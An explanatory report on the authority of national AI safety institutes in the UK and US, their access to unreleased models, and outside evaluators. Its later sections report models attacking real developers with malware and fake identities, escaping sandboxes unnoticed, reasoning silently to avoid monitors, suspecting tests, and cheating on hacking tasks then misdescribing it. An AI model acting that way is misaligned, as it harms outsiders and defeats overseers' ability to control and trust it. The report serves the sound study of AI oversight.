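# Authority and credibility of national AI safety institutes in international networks

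## What national AI safety institutes are and where their authority comes from

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now have a similar body, though some call it a center or an office. The models come from frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that build the most capable systems.

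Most national institutes cannot compel developers to act and depend on trust instead. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the earliest institutes and found that they were technical government bodies with a clear brief for advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office is the exception because it can fine companies.

The two oldest institutes have both changed their names. The British one opened as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and became the AI Security Institute, with the same initials, in February 2025. In this report, "the UK institute" refers to it under either name. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. "The US center" refers to it under any of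 its three names.

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government argued that it needed such a body because most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. The new institute would evaluate models, carry out safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its evaluations would cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether it could harm society, how strong its safeguards were, and whether people could lose control of it. The institute's work has since broadened, and the October 2026 entries in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* include a study of safeguards for protein-design models and a set of views on good technical practice at frontier developers.

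### One test, from request to report

The UK institute has no legal power to demand an unreleased model, so it needs the developer's permission to test one. Developers usually give permission through a voluntary agreement, a contract or memorandum that grants access the law does not require. The most valuable thing a developer can offer is pre-deployment access, which lets an institute test a model before its public release.

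UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes how staff write, review and approve their experiments, along with a draft of the report, before they connect to the model. This commits them to a method in advance and saves time later. They give each company and each exercise a code name and restrict access to a named list of people. They ask the developer for more access than customers will get: a version of the model without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, a way to switch safeguards off, and the ability to train the model further on particular tasks.

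OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, is a good example because the British and American testers both wrote about it at length. In their joint report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described separate tests in three areas: hacking, biology, and software and AI development. Staff first tried the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that made the model appear weaker than it was. They found that the early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. They then ran the full set, found remaining bugs, returned to the practice tasks, and ran everything again before writing up the results.

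In the hacking tests, o1 acted as an agent, working toward a goal step by step. At each step, the testers' software sent it the task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model replied with a command, which the software ran in an isolated virtual environment, and the software included the result in its next message. The American team gave each model ten attempts at each of 40 public challenges from hacking competitions, with a limit of 100 messages per attempt. A challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The o1 model solved 18 of the 40 challenges (45%), compared with 35% for the best older model.

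A difference of ten percentage points is only slightly larger than the standard error, which is about eight points for a score of 45% on 40 tasks. The testers calculated the standard error as the standard deviation across tasks divided by the square root of N − 1, where N is the number of tasks. However, o1 solved every challenge that any of the comparison models had solved, plus three more in cryptography, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a summary from NIST, the standards agency that houses the US center. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read the transcripts and gave their views on how realistic the challenges were.

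The two institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before o1 came out on December 5, 2024. They published their findings on December 18, but the UK institute withheld its biology results. The decision to release o1 was OpenAI's, and the institutes firmly warned readers not to treat the findings as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release.

Institutes often have little time to test a model before its release. The UK institute received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, seven days before launch, according to the dates in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. In 2024, the institute estimated that a light round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting the results. It estimated that the deepest testing, in which experts probe a model by hand, takes several weeks, so little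 of it can be done in seven days.

### Bletchley Park, Seoul and San Francisco

The arrangement dates from a summit at Bletchley Park in England. On November 2, 2023, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met ten AI companies there and agreed that it was important to test the next generation of models together, before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session, also records a plan for governments to share results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely. As its contribution, the UK launched its institute, which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team with £100 million in initial funding. Leading companies had already pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their models.

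Six months later, on May 21, 2024, the same ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) and declared a "shared ambition" to form an international network. Germany and Italy signed but were not members when the network took shape. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that both had been potential members, but in September the US government named Kenya as the last member for the time being.

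The network held its first meeting in San Francisco on November 21, 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. (It took a new name in December 2025.) The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described themselves as technical organisations and set four priorities:

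- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common best practices for testing
- shared approaches to interpreting test results
- inclusion of countries at all levels of development

The words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" qualify every item on that list. The statement gave members no duty to share anything and no right to see one another's results.

The United States was the network's first chair. At the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that members had already completed a joint testing exercise, in which several of them test the same model with an agreed method. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, so testers didn't need permission. Members are very unequally placed to test closed models. The rest rely on the access, staff or home companies of the UK and the US, the network's leading members.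 The network's credibility with outsiders could therefore owe a good deal to two of its ten members.

### Power, influence and belief

Legal authority is the power under law to demand access or information and to punish refusal. Expert authority is the influence a body has when others accept its findings because they think it competent and honest. Credibility is how much a given audience believes those findings. The three are easy to confuse because they usually occur together, but each can exist without the others.

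Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks, had extensive legal authority and, until the financial crisis, a reputation for competence. It kept its legal powers until 2013, several years after it lost that reputation. *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power*, a study of agencies whose influence comes from their image, treats the FSA as a case in which only a major crisis dispelled a mistaken belief in an agency's abilities.

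The UK institute, by contrast, has authority based on its expertise and cannot require developers to let it test their models. Companies have worked with it to fix vulnerabilities in their models before wide use, a result that ministers credited to "close working relationships" in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In September 2026, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

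The best example of credibility without either kind of authority comes from medicine. Between 1992 and 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) paid the Mitre Corporation, a nonprofit consultancy, to review five applications to change the terms of existing drug approvals. Mitre reached the same recommendation as the agency's own staff every time, in two to four months and for at most $70,000 each. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, cites these reviews in *Drug Kingpin* (2010), in Issues in Science and Technology, as proof that outside review works. Miller found Mitre's findings credible, but the FDA still made every decision.

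Credibility depends on competence, independence and openness about methods. In the o1 test, the testers showed competence by patiently hunting for bugs. Their independence is harder to assess, because they had no stake in OpenAI's sales but needed its consent to begin. Openness let outsiders check the work, which can be uncomfortable. Because both documents are public, anyone can see that the technical report gives o1 a success rate of 46% on one group of British hacking tasks, while NIST's summary gives 36%.

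A body can also gain on one of these counts while losing on another. In July 2026, AI agents in one of the UK institute's hacking tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet, which raised a question about the institute's competence. In UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff described what had happened, admitted that they had not reconsidered their internet rules quickly enough as models improved, and announced plans for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This response was very open, but observers may disagree about whether it makes up for the lapse.

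### Carpenter's audiences

The idea that a public body has a separate reputation with each group that watches it owes much to Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studied the FDA for many years. The FDA has the legal authority to keep a drug off the American market, but Carpenter argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that its power came primarily from a reputation for competence and vigilance, which it built over the twentieth century and which also limited what it could do.

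Carpenter calls the groups that hold this reputation audiences. Congress, the courts, the press, drug companies, scientists and patients all watch the same agency but look for different things. By Miller's summary, they ask whether the agency gets its decisions right, whether it has the know-how to do so, whether it follows proper procedure, and whether it behaves morally, including whether industry has captured it. To keep these groups content, the FDA has used advisory committees, public hearings and what *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, calls selective transparency.

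Miller disagreed in part, and argued that the pursuit of reputation makes regulators too cautious, because an official who approves a harmful drug can lose their career, while one who delays a useful drug is seldom criticized. A national AI safety institute doesn't approve models, so it can't delay them, but it can protect its reputation by never calling a model safe or unsafe, as the o1 testers did. The people who decide whether to release the model then get less help from it. The testers' restraint also had a respectable scientific reason, since the methods were new, but it is hard for outsiders to tell such caution from self-protection.

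Carpenter distinguishes three kinds of power: giving orders, keeping products off the market, and shaping the terms and methods that everybody else uses. The FDA has all three, and its reputation developed alongside a strong statute. Most national institutes have only the third, though it has real effects. For example, the American team built its o1 hacking tests on Inspect, a free software framework from the UK institute. But Carpenter's history of the FDA cannot show how much influence a body without a statute can gain from its reputation.

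Ministers named much the same four audiences in the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*: AI companies, parts of the British government, foreign counterparts and the public.

Because developers give institutes access to unreleased products, they care most about competence, including the ability to keep secrets and contain dangerous experiments. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI announced that it would review its whole approach to outside testing, including when to allow testers internet access or weaker safeguards. A company that worries about leaks may not find a more open institute any more attractive.

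The home government pays for the work and wants answers it can act on. Many of those answers will never become public. UK AISI says it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material, though they give governments a basis for deciding whether to intervene. Ministers can see the secret findings, so they have less need of published ones. They care that an institute is independent of the companies, since they could hardly act on a finding that a company had shaped, but they may care less that it is independent of ministers.

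Foreign governments usually cannot see the secret findings, and the testers do not answer to them, so they cannot be sure that a result would have been the same if it had hurt the host country's companies. A method they can repeat is more useful to them than an assurance. The network's launch left room for doubt because, in the same fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a task force on AI and national security whose purposes included strengthening "American leadership in AI innovation".

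Most people will never read a technical report, so they judge an institute by its results and by whether its testers seem too friendly with the companies. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette, in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), that the FDA's reputation with the mass public rests on a belief that it has kept people safe and generally gets things right. An institute founded in 2023 has had little time to earn that belief, and its successes are hard to see because the public doesn't hear about flaws that companies fix before release.

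Satisfying one audience can mean disappointing another. The UK institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, as the trade association techUK (2024) noted, since a developer that knew the questions could prepare its model for them. But this secrecy also stops foreign governments from repeating the tests. Technical measures can reduce some of the friction. Anthropic lets outside testers work under settings that store none of their content, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), so the testers can keep their questions from the developer. There is no similar technical remedy for a foreign government's suspicions.

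### Close to companies, close to ministers

The larger difficulty is that an institute needs close relationships with AI developers, and these make people doubt it. To test an unreleased model, it needs a developer to trust it with confidential information. The UK institute's founders hoped to borrow staff from AI companies and to act as a "trusted intermediary" between firms and government. The institute later described itself as a constructive partner to developers while pointing to its lack of conflicts of interest. All of that may be sincere, but it also fits what political scientists call capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it monitors. *Regulating by Repute*, a Michigan Law Review essay on Carpenter's book, presents the FDA's reputation as a possible safeguard against capture, because an agency that depends on its reputation has a reason to resist industry pressure.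 That reason is weaker for an institute that would lose access to developers' models by resisting.

Institutes also attract suspicion because they are close to government. The UK institute is part of a ministry, and its founders promised funding for the rest of the decade only if it could show a continuing need for the money. Both leading members also draw on their security services for knowledge that no university has. This improves their tests, but a foreign government may discount the findings of a body that answers to ministers and works with security services. An institute that moved away from government would lose money and expertise, just as one that moved away from developers would lose access to models.

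Cooperation between institutes helps if members check one another's work, but it could also do harm. *Reputation‐Sourced Authority* warns that a network of audiences can sustain a false image of an agency. Ten institutes that vouch for one another without repeating one another's tests would be such a network.

The record since 2023 can help answer three questions: how much a body with no power to compel developers can achieve through trust, especially when a developer has something to lose; how much of the network's standing depends on the UK and the US; and what happens to the other members when either of those two loses its access, funding or reputation.

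## The UK institute and its access to unreleased models

AI companies promised the British government access to their models before it had an institute. In spring 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, persuaded the heads of leading AI companies to let officials test their newest models before release, according to TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety*. In June, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access". The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what kind of data the companies had pledged to share. In his November speech, published by the UK government as *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" Britain already had.

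These political promises were not backed by contracts, and some companies were slow to act on them. In April 2024 Politico, citing four people close to the matter, reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and had not given the institute access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. In an update soon afterwards, UK AISI reported "real engagement" from leading companies and said it had tested one frontier model before deployment.

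Clegg's complaint was self-interested but reasonable. A developer's engineers have to set up each test, protect the company's secrets and answer questions in the last weeks before a launch. A second government that asks for the same thing adds to this work and brings little benefit unless its testers find problems everyone else has missed.

### What developers got in return

The institute inherited the taskforce's initial £100 million, which helped it hire people whom developers would take seriously. In 2025 it advertised jobs for technical specialists at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but low for a frontier developer. Some of these specialists work on adversarial machine learning, the study of how to trick or break AI models. AISI says they work closely with developers to find weaknesses and strengthen safeguards.

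A rich company can hire good machine-learning researchers, but it has much more trouble hiring people who know what intelligence agencies know about attackers. Anthropic gave this as a reason for working with governments, citing their expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling, CyberScoop reported. It also said that deeper access could lead government testers to more sophisticated vulnerabilities, so on this view a developer gets more useful findings by showing the institute more.

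Companies later signed formal agreements one at a time. Anthropic signed a memorandum with the British government in February 2025, and OpenAI signed one in July. Both covered the use of AI in public services as well as work with the institute. Google DeepMind later signed a research memorandum, which AISI describes as expanding an existing collaboration.

By February 2026 the institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. The institute says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, though some were already on the market at the time. This was fast progress for a body that could cite one pre-release test in spring 2024.

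### Safeguards that developers rebuilt

The clearest benefit of access came from testing safeguards. Between May and August 2025, the institute attacked the protections against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents the work as an example of what voluntary cooperation can achieve.

The institute's testers saw far more than a customer would. OpenAI gave them prototypes of safeguards that it had not made public and versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and let them see its internal safety monitoring. An ordinary user whose dangerous request is refused cannot tell which layer of protection caused the refusal. Testers who can see the monitoring can learn which attempts set off an alarm, and they can use the models with guardrails removed to see what a model would have given away if a filter had failed.

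The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. In response, the company made engineering fixes, improved how it enforced its policies and trained its classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) on the weak points.

Anthropic made a bigger change after government testers working with the company found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that standard detection tools could miss. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture because it thought the flaw was too severe to patch. The American and British institutes both worked with Anthropic in this period, so the UK institute cannot take all the credit for the change.

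Both accounts come from the developers, who like to show that cooperation works. They are still good evidence that the testers found real faults, because a company would not rebuild its defenses just to please a government. The evidence that the products became safe is weaker, since nobody can tell from a list of repaired faults how many remain.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026 the institute published a test of what models can do with their safeguards switched off. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike many hacking tests, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

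Each model began on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no login details. It had to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering a coded form of the administrator's password. The testers told it nothing else. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

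Staff had planned to use the cyber test for several months. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* describes one solution that took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. It also quotes Henry de Zoete, the institute's head, who had expected the tests to last much longer.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had automated protection but no human defenders, and the institute had turned off one of Windows' main security features for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

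Even so, the NCSC used the result to tell British organisations to reconsider their risk assessments. By then, GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks. The institute had no power to delay the launch, but its findings gave another public body a reason to warn the people whom the technology might harm.

### Late access, refused access and a serious accident

Developers decide whether and when to show the institute a model, and which version to show. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute over the promises of 2023 and 2024. Google released the model in March 2025 and published safety information only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. The company replied that it was keeping them, and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had checked the model. Vague promises allow such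 disputes because a company can test a model thoroughly but too late for outsiders to use the results.

In July 2026, some testers said they were getting far less time than before to test models ahead of release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), while computing power was getting more expensive and the models' abilities were becoming harder to measure.

That same month, the institute gave developers a reason to hesitate to give it access. Between July 25 and 28, it tested seven models in 122 attempts at hacking tasks on two simulated networks. Staff later found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those attempts, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The developers' real-time filters were off so that the testers could see the models' full abilities.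 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that internet access was on, which was the institute's normal practice at the time.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 wrongly treated two real software developers as targets. It created fake accounts, submitted code with hidden malware, and used a second false identity to vouch for the code. One developer refused it, and the institute has found no real-world harm. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour of a security alert. They have since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior and worked on stronger isolation and monitoring (AISI, 2026).

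Anthropic refused the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 less than two months after the accident. Whatever the company's reasons, the institute could do nothing about the refusal. Within a few months, Anthropic chose to restore access and gave the institute a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, with the safeguards off.

There is also a growing problem with testing models before release. According to Inc. Russia, the institute's leaders warned in a letter to the prime minister, published on November 30, 2026, that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before launching them, and may never launch some of them. If such a model can do harm while its makers use it for research, a test in the week before launch comes too late. The leaders also admit in the letter that much of their evidence comes from the developers' own estimates.

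### Models that suspect a test

Even with early access, a tester learns little if the model behaves differently under examination. AISI returns to this concern throughout *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, which deals with monitorability, or how far a monitoring system can catch an AI agent doing something wrong. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

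One experiment measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down its working, which leaves nothing to check for a monitor that reads written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about one in six runs there. The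 monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

The finding that bears most on the institute's credibility came from a pre-release test of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of the runs, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. When a model suspects it is being tested, evaluators can still learn what it is able to do, but they learn much less about how it would behave when it thinks it is unobserved.

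Suppose a tester runs a model 100 times and sees no bad behavior. If all the runs resemble normal use, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of bad behavior is below about 3%. This upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of informative runs. But if the model behaves well whenever it considers that it might be in a test, and only four of the 100 runs are therefore informative, the limit rises to about 53%. A model could then misbehave half the time and still produce the same clean result.

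The 96% figure does not establish this worst case. A model can consider the possibility of a test and then reject it, or behave the same way regardless. It can also suspect a test without writing so, which would make the remaining 4% less informative than they look. Testers need to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic's own documentation for Mythos 5.2 for offering little or no estimate of this effect. Anthropic's reviewers, who used tools that read a model's internal activity, found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of their audit transcripts. They used a different test and a stricter definition, so this figure cannot be compared with the institute's 96%.

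Conversely, a model that mistakes the real world for a test may behave worse than it would with ordinary users. In July, the Mythos 5 agent wrote that GitHub, the website where it was submitting malicious code, was probably real, but it seems to have concluded that the developers there were part of the exercise.

In a later simulation with no access to real systems, the institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra would exceed the scope of a hacking task and attack outsiders. The model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The rate fell substantially when the testers stated that anything not on their list was out of bounds. Part of the problem was therefore unclear rules, which an institute can fix without anyone's permission.

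Measures of ability have a related weakness, because counting only solved tasks can overrate models that cheat. In another study, the institute found that all five frontier models cheated on hacking tasks, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. For example, they looked up answers online or attacked the testing software. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models described their behavior as wrong less than half the time.

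The institute published all of these results itself, including those that weaken its own findings, which should raise its credibility with anyone who values openness. The results also mean that when the institute finds no problems with a model's conduct, that finding deserves less weight than it would have in 2024, though the discovery of a working attack or a broken safeguard deserves as much weight as before.

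### Evaluators with a desk at the company

To find out whether a model's suspicions change its behavior, a tester needs access to the model's internals and to information about how the developer trained it. Some private evaluators now appear to have more of this access than the institute, judging by published accounts of its tests. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, the nonprofit due to review the July accident, had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

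Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees can talk to the METR team much as they would to a colleague. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access so far, and the company's other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

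OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. A critic said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

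Publication terms differ a good deal, even within one company. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) gives the detailed terms for Apollo and Transluce.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, with six staff on site | Anthropic has no veto. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. |
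| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication. |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, with six staff for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. It must confirm what employees say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it independently. |
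| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in one large training run | METR publishes, subject to OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings. |
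| UK institute | Pre-release models, sometimes with safeguards off | The institute publishes its own reports and withholds sensitive results. The detailed terms of its access agreements are not public. |

Evaluators with deep access can find faults that no test of a finished model would reveal. In a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined the company's monitoring system from the inside. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive material, and the evaluators could not independently say what it had removed. OpenAI later told them that it had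 patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify this.

Private evaluators also struggle to be independent, because the companies choose them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what its assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. The UK institute also depends on a company's consent, but taxpayers fund it and it can draw on secret intelligence. Like METR, it isn't limited to one developer. Four companies shared their most capable internal models with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), then approved which non-public details it could disclose.

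The institute's position is less unusual than it was in 2023, when few outsiders could see an unreleased model. A developer that wants outside approval can now choose between a government body and several nonprofits, and offer each different terms. That may weaken the institute in negotiations, but it could also help, because the institute can point to what Anthropic gives METR and ask for the same.

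### From the science ministry to the prime minister's office

The institute's place in government also changed in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The stated aim was to focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The new name suited the work that developers valued most, because governments know things about security that developers do not.

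In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the incoming prime minister, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its leaders now have direct access to the prime minister. They addressed their November warning to him, and he saw the Zero Energy results before publication. It is therefore more awkward for a developer to refuse the institute access, because the institute is part of the prime minister's own office.

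An institute so close to a political leader also depends more on that leader's interest, and outsiders have more reason to wonder whether politics affects what it publishes and when. There is no public evidence so far that ministers have changed a result.

### A legal duty or goodwill

Parliament could require developers to give the institute access, so that it no longer depends on their consent. The refusal over Mythos 5.1 is the best argument for doing so. A voluntary system offers the least protection in the cases that matter most, because a developer with something to hide has the strongest reason to refuse a test. A legal duty would also apply to every company, so those that cooperate would no longer be at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority and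 a bank cannot make them leave.

Opponents of compulsion can point to the deep access developers have given voluntarily. In 2025 OpenAI showed the institute unfinished safeguards and its own monitoring systems, which a statute drafted a few years earlier would probably not have listed. A company under a legal duty might hand over only what the law required, and do so through its lawyers. Britain also has limited power over American companies. It can set conditions for selling a product in the UK, but it would struggle to inspect a model that a company in California uses only internally.

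In public, the institute favors voluntary cooperation over compulsion. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wants to contribute to shared technical standards instead. This is weak evidence that compulsion would fail, because the institute still needs the companies' permission to access their unreleased models and could hardly take a different position in public.

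The events of 2026 also suggest that companies' goodwill depends partly on pressure. OpenAI brought in its four assessors after the Hugging Face break-in, and linked the decision to commitments it had made under an accord with the White House. Its offer had shrunk by the time it was put in writing. Anthropic made its offer to METR in the same tense autumn. If pressure produces access, a modest legal duty would not necessarily destroy cooperation.

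The strongest case is for a narrow law, which could require developers to tell the institute about their most capable models, including those they use only internally, and to allow a minimum period for testing before release. Deeper cooperation could stay voluntary. Such a law would have prevented the gap over Mythos 5.1, but it would be hard to enforce for models used only internally.

A law of this kind would not solve the problem of models that recognise a test. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that forced disclosure works when the obstacle is a trade secret but becomes less effective when the system being examined adjusts to the examination. Rost presents this as a hypothesis drawn from six cases, and the institute's figures for Mythos 5.2 make it more plausible. Better methods would have to come from researchers, many of whom work at the companies,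 and their cooperation is the most important thing the institute could lose if relations turn hostile.

For now the institute is trying persuasion again. According to Inc. Russia, it plans to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks on monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research and managing risk. Developers currently set their own limits on acceptable risk, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to them.

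## The US center between developers and the White House

The UK institute has a secure place in its government but has to keep persuading American companies to give it access. The US center, by contrast, signed testing agreements with five large American developers between 2024 and 2026, but in 2026 it lost two directors, much of its freedom to publish and a central part of its job.

### Agreements with five developers

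Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the center in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Each company's memorandum gave the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers, points out that these agreements did not provide for any public account of the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

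The Trump administration kept the agreements but gave the center a new purpose. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety", and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made the center the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. The center was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

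The center would also compare American models with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign systems, and defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. That last duty is awkward for a testing body, because a foreign regulator who receives its findings gets them from an office whose job includes resisting foreign regulation.

On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave the center versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from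 other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the announcement as a sharp change for a White House that had put speed ahead of guardrails. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company thought it too dangerous to release to the public.

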